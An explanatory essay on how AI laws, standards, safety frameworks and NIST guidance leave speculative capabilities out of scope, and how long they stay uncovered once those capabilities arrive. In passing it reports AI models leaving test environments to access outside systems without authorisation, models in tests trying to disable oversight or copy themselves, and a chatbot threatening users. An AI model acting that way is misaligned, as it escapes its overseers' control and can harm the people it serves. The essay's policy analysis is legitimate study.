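# How AI policy and safety documents leave speculative capabilities out of scope, and what happens when those capabilities arrive

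## What it means to leave a capability out of scope

The scope of a document is the set of things its rules, advice or tests apply to. People who write laws, standards and safety policies for artificial intelligence (AI) have to set that scope while the technology is still changing, and many have left out capabilities they thought unlikely, far off or too poorly understood to write rules for. Such a choice is a scope exclusion, whether they state it openly or build it into a definition. Some of these are transformative capabilities, meaning ones that would change society, security or the pace of research on a large scale. An example is the ability of an AI system to do AI research on its own. People who exclude a capability because they doubt it will come soon are acting on a low credence, meaning they think it has a small probability of arriving within some period.

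### Four kinds of document

Two laws that apply to the most advanced AI models are the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which requires large AI developers to publish their safety policies.

Committees of engineers, company staff and officials write technical standards, which turn a general duty into procedures that an auditor can check. Public agencies publish guidance with a similar purpose. One of them, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), set speculative risks aside in its guidance on generative AI. A missing standard can delay a law. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed that the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems should wait until standards and other aids were ready, or until December 2027 at the latest for systems on one of the Act's two lists, according to its *Report adopted pursuant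 to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026).

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The developer writes the policy itself and decides who may change it. At Anthropic, for example, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" propose changes and the board approves them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025 (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

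The fourth kind, the evaluation suite, is a set of tasks that researchers use to score a model. Universities, companies and government institutes all build these suites. A suite also has a scope, because it tests only the abilities that someone has written a task for.

These documents take their scope from one another. The European Union's *Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, and companies that sign it must adopt a framework. The independent experts who chaired the drafting explained, in a statement among the *AI Act Documents*, that they wrote the safety chapter assuming only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under it. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describe benchmark projects that address the Code's risk categories, such as cyber offence. If test builders work from the Code's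 list, a risk that its drafters left off may have no test as well as no rule.

Being in scope has practical effects, which the Code sets out unusually clearly. A company that signs must analyse every systemic risk it identifies, and the analysis must include model evaluations. The company must also assign responsibility for managing these risks at each level of the organisation and give the people responsible appropriate resources. Being in scope can also create a duty, though its force varies a great deal. An evaluation suite binds nobody by itself, while SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. Staff can still study a risk that lies outside every document, but they have no claim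 on anyone's time or money, and outsiders have no commitment to hold them to.

### Exclusion, deferral, silence and low priority

A document can fail to cover a capability fully in four ways that are easy to confuse. The clauses below are invented examples about self-copying, in which an AI model installs itself on outside computers without permission.

| Form | Clause in a company policy | Position on the day a model copies itself |
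|---|---|---|
| Stated exclusion | "This policy does not cover self-copying, which no present model can do." | Nobody has a duty, but any reader can see that the reason has lapsed. |
| Deferral | "The next version will set a test for self-copying." | Nobody has a duty yet, and the authors owe a clause. |
| Silence | "Staff will test each model for help with weapons and cyberattacks." | Nobody has a duty, and outsiders cannot tell whether the authors ever considered the matter. |
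| Low priority | "Staff will run a short test for self-copying once a year." | Somebody has a test to run, possibly months late. |

Stated exclusions are the easiest to dispute. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells models to businesses, excluded radiological and nuclear risks and risks from autonomous or self-replicating models. According to Stelling and colleagues, its reason was that studies of how likely these risks are to arise and cause harm remain "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Whether or not that reason is a good one, better studies would remove it. Other stated exclusions don't depend on how plausible a risk seems, so forecasts have no bearing on them. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) omits military uses because they fall outside its research focus, even though it describes their risks as serious.

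More often, developers omit a risk without explanation. Nine of the twelve developers that Stelling and colleagues reviewed monitor between two and four areas of risk, and most don't explain why they leave out the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that existing frameworks tend to concentrate on a subset of risks. A developer might omit a risk because it thinks the risk is unlikely, lacks the staff to monitor it or overlooked it, and each of those reasons would call for a different remedy.

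Writers who defer a capability, rather than omit it, acknowledge the gap. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) scores vague safety standards "deferred to future development" one step above no standards. Whether deferral deserves the higher score depends largely on whether it comes with a deadline. If a policy's writers promise to return to a subject by a given year, others can complain if they miss it. Anthropic left its upper safety levels largely undefined and said only that it hoped to fill them in later.

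Of the four forms, only low priority keeps the capability in scope. Microsoft's framework works partly in this way. Staff run a less intensive "leading indicator" assessment on each model, and a deeper one only if the model shows frontier capabilities. The first assessment may miss something, but staff still have to run it.

A single document can mix these forms, as in the European Commission's first scheduled review of the AI Act's lists of prohibited practices and high-risk uses. Commission staff sorted 3,791 reported AI incidents into six categories, one of them for hypothetical risks that had not yet caused harm, and excluded that category from further analysis. They deferred the question of whether to add new subject areas to the high-risk list because the Act does not require an answer until August 2028. They also marked certain products for monitoring, including chatbots that offer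 emotional support. Monitoring falls between deferral and low priority because officials have to look again, but most makers of such chatbots have no new duties in the meantime.

### Why a small chance can matter

An exclusion lasts until somebody revises the document, so a chance of a few per cent a year is a weaker reason to leave a capability out than it may seem. If a capability has the same chance *p* of arriving in each year, the chance that it arrives within *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 3% annual chance and a review after five years, this gives 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. At 15% a year the result is about 56%, so the capability is more likely than not to arrive before the review.

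Review intervals range from six months to four years. METR found that Microsoft commits to discussing its framework every six months, and that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon commit to reviewing or updating theirs at least yearly. SB 53 requires a yearly review. The text on the European Commission's *Article 112* page provides for a yearly check of the AI Act's two lists, and for wider reviews in 2028 and 2029 that each repeat every four years.

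| Time until review | Arrival before review, at 3% a year | Arrival before review, at 15% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.5% | 8% |
| 1 year | 3% | 15% |
| 4 years | 11% | 48% |
| 5 years | 14% | 56% |

The formula is crude because it assumes a constant annual chance. Annual chances rarely stay constant, and in a fast-moving field they may climb steeply. A review also doesn't guarantee a revision, and reviewers can be using old evidence. The incidents in the Commission's report of May 2026, for example, stop at the end of May 2025. If drafting, approval and entry into force add two years to a five-year cycle, the 14% becomes 19%. Companies can revise their policies sooner than scheduled. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework since September 2023, four of them dated between February and May 2026.

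If a document leaves out ten capabilities, each with a 14% chance of arriving before review, there is a 78% chance that at least one will arrive, provided the ten are independent. They probably are not, because general progress tends to bring several capabilities at once. That makes it less likely that any will arrive before review, but more likely that several will arrive together.

Events that forecasters consider unlikely do sometimes happen. In 2022, a forecasting tournament brought together 169 participants, made up of experts in their fields and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, to an outcome that occurred in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong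 in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Yet a simple rule that predicted no change did better than individual forecasters, partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Someone who leaves out everything improbable will likewise be right about most items, but what matters is how serious the consequences are when they are wrong.

A clause on a speculative capability is worth including if the chance that the capability arrives before review, multiplied by the loss the clause would prevent, exceeds the clause's cost. If a clause requires a yearly test for self-copying that would take $200,000 of staff time over five years, and the chance of arrival is 14%, the clause is worth including if it would prevent a loss of more than about $1.4 million. At a 56% chance, the threshold is about $360,000. This loss includes only the harm that the clause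 would prevent, which can be far smaller than the total. For example, if the authors could amend the document within a month of the capability's arrival, writing the clause early would prevent one month of harm, though that month may be decisive if the damage is irreversible.

This calculation leaves out several things. Legislators or engineers who see a remote-sounding capability in a draft may take the rest of it less seriously, and a proposal that fails for this reason protects nobody. But drafters also lose credibility when events overturn an exclusion within a year. The evaluators who would build a test for self-copying are often the same people who test for dangers already present, and counting the staff time a clause requires does not show what they would otherwise have found. The probability is also uncertain. The two groups in the tournament gave estimates for the Olympiad that differed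 almost fourfold, and a difference that large can change whether a clause is worth including.

### Exclusion, arrival and revision

Three dates make it possible to compare cases. The exclusion date is the day the document that leaves the capability out was issued. The arrival date is the first day any AI system had the capability, and the revision date is the day a text that covers it took effect. The uncovered period runs from arrival to revision. For example, if a policy issued in January 2024 excludes self-copying, a model first copies itself in March 2025, and a new version of the policy covers self-copying from September 2026, then the capability arrives 14 months after the exclusion and the uncovered period lasts 18 months. There is no uncovered period if the revision takes effect before the capability arrives. If the capability has arrived and no revision has taken effect, the uncovered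 period is ongoing.

Revision dates can also need care, because a rule may apply before it can be enforced. The AI Act's prohibitions applied from 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing them applied only from 2 August 2026. For those 18 months, the prohibited practices were illegal but the means of enforcement were not in place.

It is harder to say when a capability has arrived, partly because people disagree about what would count. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the Olympiad medal revealed little about progress, because the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth, which they failed, was much harder. On that reading, AI had the ability behind the medal before July 2025 and the competition only displayed it publicly, so the result does not give a firm date for its arrival.

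Measurement is the other source of dispute. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" around the capability levels it had set in advance. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end. The company meanwhile applied stricter safeguards as a precaution, so the date they began cannot be treated as the date the capability arrived.

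Developers also use models internally before releasing them, so outsiders usually learn of a capability some time after it exists. A public demonstration therefore establishes the latest date the capability could have arrived, but not the earliest. In such cases the arrival date is a range, and so is the length of the uncovered period.

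## Policy papers that put general AI decades away

Some policy papers leave a capability out of scope by citing expert opinion that it is decades away and concluding that present policy need not deal with it. Between 2016 and 2019, advisers to the American, British and European authorities all treated general AI this way to some degree. General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system that matches people across the whole range of mental work. The forecast may be wrong, and even if it is right, it may not be a good reason to wait.

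### The 2016 US report

The fullest example is *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, which the US National Science and Technology Council published in October 2016, near the end of Barack Obama's presidency. The council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government, contrasted general AI with "narrow AI", which plays games, translates or recognises images. The council wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate the two, and that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow systems had made little progress.

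In the covering letter, two senior White House advisers called it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad, human-level intelligence within 20 years, or before late 2036. The report itself put general AI "at least decades" away and cited the consensus of "the private-sector expert community". A footnote gives a much wider range of expert opinion, from 2030 to centuries away. It also explains the council's caution with the example of Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, who predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, though it took 40 years.

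Figures later in the report are hard to reconcile with the letter. The council cited a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which the median respondent gave general AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022 and a 50% chance by 2040. A straight line between those two points gives a chance of about 41% by 2036, which few people would call very unlikely. The council reasonably described the survey's predictions as highly uncertain, since some of the respondents came from a conference on general AI and were probably optimists, but that uncertainty doesn't justify treating the chance as very small.

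The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The council argued that officials would best prepare for speculative risks by dealing with present problems of security, privacy and safety while funding research on longer-term capabilities. If that is right, the date of arrival hardly matters to near-term policy, and the argument depends on the forecast much less than the forecast's prominence suggests. The argument does depend on the claim that both cases call for nearly the same policies, which the council asserted without comparing the two sets.

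It still recommended that its subcommittee on AI watch for milestones and report regularly to senior officials, that the government follow progress abroad, and that companies say when a milestone was likely to be reached soon. Researchers at its workshops had suggested milestones such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does, and "transfer learning", in which a system trained on one task picks up related ones much faster. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French.

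A month later, Johnson, Schuster, Le and colleagues at Google published *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). Their system could translate Portuguese into Spanish after training only on sentence pairs that included English. This was at least a step towards the translation milestone, but the council had not specified what to do when any milestone was reached, so it is hard to say what reporting this progress would have changed.

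People who took advanced AI seriously disagreed about the White House report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of superhuman AI, called it "very promising" in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) because the council had backed research on longer-term capabilities. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected that the council had likened AI's promise to that of mobile computing. He suspected that White House staff knew this comparison was too modest and wanted to avoid alarming the public. If he was right, the report's wording is a poor guide to what its authors believed.

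### British and European advice, 2018–2019

A milder British example is the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence's *AI in the UK* (2018), which separates general from narrow AI and concentrates on the narrow systems then coming into use. Its main conclusion, according to UK Parliament's *UK can lead the way on ethical AI, says Lords Committee* (2018), was that Britain should put ethics at the centre of AI's development and use. The committee knew that a definition can be so demanding that nothing meets it, because it criticised the government for defining autonomous weapons in that way.

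A critic writing in The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* thought the Lords might be missing an existential risk by "focusing on the mundane". The critic cited a recent survey in which AI researchers gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at all tasks within 45 years. The same researchers expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but ChatGPT could already do so in November 2022. A reader who took only the 45-year figure from the survey would have had no warning of this.

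In December 2018 the European Commission published the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), written by the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, a group of outside experts it had appointed. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2019), the group's examples of "potential longer-term concerns" were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and "unsupervised recursively self-improving artificial general intelligence". The group reasoned that such developments might be very improbable from the standpoint of 2018, but that the harm could be very great. Its members had not agreed on how serious these and the other concerns in the draft were, and they asked the public for views. More than 500 comments had arrived when the consultation closed on 1 February 2019, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018).

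The group kept the heading in the final guidelines of April 2019 but moved the examples to a footnote, where it added that many people consider them unrealistic. In the main text it referred to "unknown unknowns" and called for regular assessments, which was more than the Lords offered. But it named nobody to make the assessments and set no interval between them, so it deferred the issue indefinitely.

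### Two documents that kept general AI in

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes technical standards, had the same evidence and chose differently. In December 2016, two months after the American report, it issued the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design*, with a chapter on the safety of general AI and superintelligence. *Ethically Aligned Design* argued that safety may be difficult to retrofit into more capable systems, so engineers should form good habits while systems are still weak. It did not argue that general AI or superintelligence was close. If retrofitting is hard, then the right policy before arrival does depend on whether the fears are justified, contrary to the council's reasoning. The 2019 edition has no equivalent chapter.

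In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, held a conference at Asilomar in California. Participants voted on a list of principles, and the organisers kept those that at least 90% supported. One of these, "Capability Caution", states that, as there is no consensus, people should "avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities". Three months earlier the council had cited a consensus. The two groups had probably consulted some of the same people, and the council's footnote gives a range from 2030 to centuries, which supports the Asilomar wording better than the council's. The principle is also very easy to adopt, because it only forbids drafters to assume an upper limit and doesn't require anyone to write a rule.

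### From "decades away" to "little impact"

If the council's forecast was sound, whether waiting was safe depends on how long preparation takes. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and under its later proposal some of the rules for high-risk systems could start as late as December 2027, nearly seven years on. Someone who treated 2030 as the earliest plausible date for general AI, and allowed seven years for legislation, would have had to begin in 2023. So the council could safely wait in 2016, as long as somebody was sure to revisit the policy within seven years. It recommended regular monitoring but set no date for reconsidering the policy. The calculation also leaves out safety research, and nobody can say how many years that needs.

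Whether a precaution is worthwhile also depends on how likely the capability is to arrive. If "very unlikely" means 5% over 20 years, and the annual chance is constant, the chance of arrival in the first ten years is about 2.5%. A precaution would then have to prevent a loss of about 40 times its cost to be worthwhile. If the 20-year chance is 41%, the same calculation gives a ten-year chance of about 23%, and the precaution would have to prevent a loss of only a little over four times its cost. The council had a basis for both estimates but chose policy as if it had only the lower one.

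A more serious weakness is that the forecast covered only general AI, which the council defines as a system that equals a person at the full range of cognitive tasks. Many of the dangers people associate with general AI need only some of those abilities. By September 2026, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed outside systems without authorisation, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A model can cause such incidents without equalling a person at every task. The advisers' letter did predict that machines would surpass people at "more and more tasks", but the forecast for general AI gave policymakers a reason not to ask which of those tasks would matter for safety on their own.

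Still, there were good reasons for the exclusion. Nobody in 2016 knew what general AI would look like. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared only in June 2017, and rules written before then might well have been aimed at household robots or game-playing programs. Past predictions also gave grounds for scepticism. The council cited a review of 95 predictions made between 1950 and 2012, most of which placed general AI about 20 years ahead. It also cited a review of technology forecasts in general, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That finding is as much a reason to doubt confident predictions of a late arrival as of an early one, though every mistaken AI forecast the council listed was too optimistic.

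The council was also right that work on present problems builds skills officials can use later. A government that has learned to test software for security flaws is better placed to test whether an AI model can find them. These are reasons not to write detailed rules early, but the council could still have set a date to revisit the question and named an event that would bring that date forward. Both would have taken little effort.

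### When governments changed course

The British government was the first to change its position. In its *National AI Strategy* of September 2021, it stated that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. "Non-aligned" here means pursuing aims that conflict with human ones. The strategy came three years and five months after the Lords' report and 14 months before ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's release cannot explain the change.

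In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, 28 countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. The signatories, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. They defined those models by comparison with the most advanced ones of the day, so they did not have to say when general AI would come. Two days before the summit, and seven years after the council's report, President Joe Biden had signed an order requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

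In February 2024 a different Lords committee found a "non-zero likelihood" of existential risks from AI, but not within three years, according to a peer's account in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*. The peer called this "not very reassuring" for anyone hoping to live longer than that. The committee's chair, Baroness Stowell, warned against missing opportunities "out of caution for far-off and improbable risks", DIGIT reported. A three-year forecast is a better basis for excluding a risk than "decades", because it has an end date, in this case February 2027.

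In a January 2026 debate, Baroness Ritchie reminded ministers of a promise to consult and legislate on general AI and superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Ranger replied that most experts expected general AI between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", and turned to the needs of small AI businesses "right here, right now" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Officials were already testing for some of the abilities that such a forecast makes seem remote. In another exchange that winter, the government told the Lords that its AI Security Institute had run more than 30 tests of advanced models in about two months, against "red lines" that include self-replication and deception (Westminster Brief).

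US policy changed in 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2 June order directing agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled attacks and to work with companies on security. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino reports that they agreed developers should monitor the capabilities and alignment of their most advanced models during both training and use. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would each check the work. The commitments apply to existing dangers, such as cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons, so they hold regardless of forecasts about general AI. They are also voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating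 ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

"Super intelligence" in the accord's title refers to AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, so the title does not mean that the government has made rules for superhuman machines. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order, published as The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order uses the existing legal definition of AI for Super Intelligence, which covers machine-based systems, including spam filters, that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. The law firm Wiley (2026), in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, advised clients that the order changes federal terminology but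 not the range of technologies that federal law covers. That could change, because Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

In 2016 the White House used "super-intelligent" for machines far beyond human ability, and set them aside. Ten years later it applied nearly the same word to all AI, so a federal drafter who wants to write about the narrower subject now has to define it. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that federal departments mix the new term and "artificial intelligence" on their websites, and that California's governor has told state agencies to keep "artificial intelligence". It also quotes a social media post in which Representative Ted Lieu said Congress would reserve the new term for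 systems at or near "the high bar of super intelligence".

### What forecasters expect now

Anyone who wants to exclude general AI on the basis of a forecast today has to choose among estimates that differ by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) gives the views of a panel that the institute polled in April and May. The shortest estimates come from two founders of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis (*'It's Soon'*, The Free Press Journal, October 2026) and Shane Legg (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, Digg, November 2026).

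| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Machines outperform people at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| The same researchers | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| Experts, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI beats top-tenth professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes this century |
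| Superforecasters, 2026 (same panel) | The same | Median 2047, if it comes this century |
| Hassabis, October 2026 | A system with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |

Part of the spread in forecasts comes from how the milestone is defined. Grace and colleagues surveyed one group of people and got answers that differed by 69 years depending on whether they asked about tasks or occupations, even though an occupation is made up of tasks. When a drafter writes that experts expect general AI in a certain year, that year therefore often depends on which question the drafter chose.

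Definitions explain only part of the gap between these forecasts. Hassabis's milestone is about as demanding as the institute's, but his date is some 20 years earlier. He sees unreleased systems that outside experts do not, but he also runs a company that gains from the belief that general AI is near. The panel has no such stake, but its members answered before the second half of 2026, and both superforecasters and experts had badly underestimated the Mathematical Olympiad result of 2025. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the year by which the researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. A policy paper that relied on the 2022 figure would have been out of date before most legislatures could have acted on it.

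## Guidance that admits only risks with evidence behind them

In July 2024, NIST published the Generative AI Profile, a volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* with voluntary advice for organisations that build or use generative AI. The profile covers only risks with "an existing empirical evidence base" and leaves out "speculative risks" that might arise in more advanced systems. NIST explained that some risks were unknown, others were hard to estimate, and the science of measuring AI was immature. It added that future updates might include more risks.

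Whether NIST lists a risk can matter in court. Organisations that adopt NIST's measures may be able to cite them as a defence against negligence claims, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's commentary *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024). By the same logic, a company that ignored a risk could point out that the government's guidance had left it out.

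### The twelve risks that passed

| Risk on NIST's list | Evidence or reasoning NIST gave |
|---|---|
| Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Studies in which language models helped little more than a search engine |
| Confabulation (confident false statements) | Frequent errors on legal questions |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Models that gave usable instructions for dangerous acts |
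| Data privacy | Models that revealed personal data from their training text |
| Environmental impacts | Carbon from training one model equal to 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York |
| Harmful bias or homogenisation | Image generators that show too few women as judges or chief executives |
| Human–AI configuration | People who rely on AI too much, or avoid it without good reason |
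| Information integrity | A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon that briefly moved the stock market |
| Information security | Reports that models can find some software flaws and write code to exploit them |
| Intellectual property | Models that reproduce memorised training material |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Online businesses that make intimate images of people without their consent |
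| Value chain and component integration | Training datasets too large for people to check |

The evidence in the first row counts against the risk. NIST acknowledged that existing tools lacked some of the weapons-related abilities it described, but listed the risk anyway. So in practice a risk could be included if researchers had studied it, even if they had found little evidence for it. That worked out well, because in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards when they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

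NIST defined risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad its consequences would be. Its filter measures neither, so it would admit a mild risk with a long literature but exclude a severe one that nobody had studied.

President Biden's order of October 2023, which commissioned the profile, named three dangers of powerful models: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws, and evasion of human control through deception. NIST listed the first two but left out evasion of human control. It also left out AI systems that copy themselves or do AI research, and it mentioned effects on the labour market without listing them as a risk.

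In the April 2024 draft, NIST's description of "human–AI configuration" included mis-specified goals and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. The final description covers only how people respond to AI. The draft also had twelve risks, with more than 400 suggested actions according to Hogan Lovells' *Mitigating Generative AI Risks*, compared with a little over 200 in the final text. Halving the number of actions probably made the profile easier to use, but narrowing the description removed the one heading under which a company might have looked for guidance on a model that misleads its operators.

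### What NIST has added since

In June 2026, the web page for NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* still offered only the July 2024 version of the profile. The page also carried a notice that the main framework, from January 2023, was under revision.

NIST has covered parts of the gap in separate documents. It issued a draft on the misuse of powerful models the same day it released the profile, and revised the draft in January 2025. In that draft, NIST asks developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model before they build it, which is the kind of looking ahead it declined to do in the profile. A later draft on cybersecurity has a section on resisting AI-enabled attacks, as Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* describes. NIST also asked the public how to secure AI agents, systems that take actions such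 as running code in pursuit of a goal, and began planning security guidance for them, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*.

NIST began publishing more often in the autumn of 2026. With the NSA and CISA, it published voluntary practices for incidents in which agents take significant actions that nobody told them to take (*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, 2026). In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a meeting of more than 400 people about harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a draft for comment until 22 February. "Uplift" means the extra ability a person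 gains from using AI, which was the issue in those early studies of weapons.

The October practices cover much of what NIST had excluded almost 27 months earlier, in 2024. It is less clear when the excluded capabilities arrived. In December 2024 the evaluation group Apollo Research reported that, in tests, several leading models would try to disable oversight or copy themselves when this served a goal they had been given. Counting from that report, the capabilities went uncovered for about 22 months, and they remain uncovered for anyone who consults only the profile.

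### Why the evidence comes late

Nobody can measure the effects of a capability before it exists, so an agency that requires evidence has to wait for it to appear and then write the guidance. The capability is uncovered during both periods. The agency can shorten the second by working faster. NIST took about nine months to get from Biden's order to the final profile, which is quick for a public body. But however fast the agency writes, the capability stays uncovered at least until the evidence appears. Drafters who act on a forecast can have guidance ready when the capability arrives, if the forecast is right.

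How long evidence takes to become available (*e*) depends on who is looking for it and whether they report it. People writing public guidance can't use evidence that a company or ministry keeps private. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses several incidents from 2026, including one at RubyGems, which distributes software components, and a breach of an Australian government health portal. It warns that similar events could go unreported because the European reporting duty has important limits. Governments also withhold information. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it had not released the framework by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

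### The case for requiring evidence

The argument for evidence-based AI policy is that some rules are expensive and hard to undo, so governments should have good grounds before they adopt them. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University and 16 co-authors, makes this argument and calls for "a high evidentiary standard" where governments pursue "highly committal policy". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes these words and criticises them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a similar argument in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm.

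A second premise is that nobody can reliably quantify speculative risks. In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there are no past data for calibrating an estimate of the risk from general AI. If they are right, multiplying a 14% chance by an expected loss produces a precise figure that no evidence supports.

The third premise is that AI's transformative effects will unfold over decades. *AI as Normal Technology* predicts this because firms and institutions adopt new tools slowly, even when the tools improve fast. If so, harm would tend to appear on a small scale first, and governments could respond before it spread.

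Finally, governments can prepare without knowing which forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience. Repairing insecure software, for example, protects people against human hackers as well as AI. Their Knight Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), contrasts this approach with measures such as restrictions on which models companies may release. In a passage that Downes quotes, they object that such measures tend to act on anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones, restrict people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypass normal processes of government. They also concede in the essay that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience. This is a problem for their case, because a government that rejects restrictions in the expectation of building resilience may end up with neither.

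These premises do not justify ignoring AI's present harms. A law review notice in Jotwell points out that the "normal technology" argument does not extend to laws on deepfakes, misinformation or environmental damage. Many supporters also want governments to help produce evidence by encouraging tests before release, collecting incident reports and protecting outside researchers from legal threats.

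The premises also don't quite support what NIST did. Bommasani and his co-authors wanted strong evidence for highly committal policy, but NIST applied its filter to voluntary advice. A paragraph suggesting that companies check whether a model deceives its operators would have done little harm if the concern had proved unfounded. NIST's best defence is probably its reputation. Companies follow its guidance because they trust its measurements, and it had none on this subject.

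Which risks such guidance admits also depends on what counts as evidence. After his veto, Newsom commissioned an expert study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which took a broad view. Besides observed harm, it accepted simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other technologies, and it noted that people can know a nuclear weapon would do great damage without watching one explode. Three months later Newsom signed SB 53. By the report's standard, NIST could have included loss of control as soon as there were laboratory tests of it.

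### The replies

Casper and his co-authors accept that policy needs evidence, but they object that the existing evidence is a biased sample. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, for instance, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also prefer to study effects that are easy to measure, and industry pays for much of their work. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* has seventeen authors, and Casper and colleagues note that five had business affiliations that the article did not list, though it later carried a note that such affiliations existed. These affiliations are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

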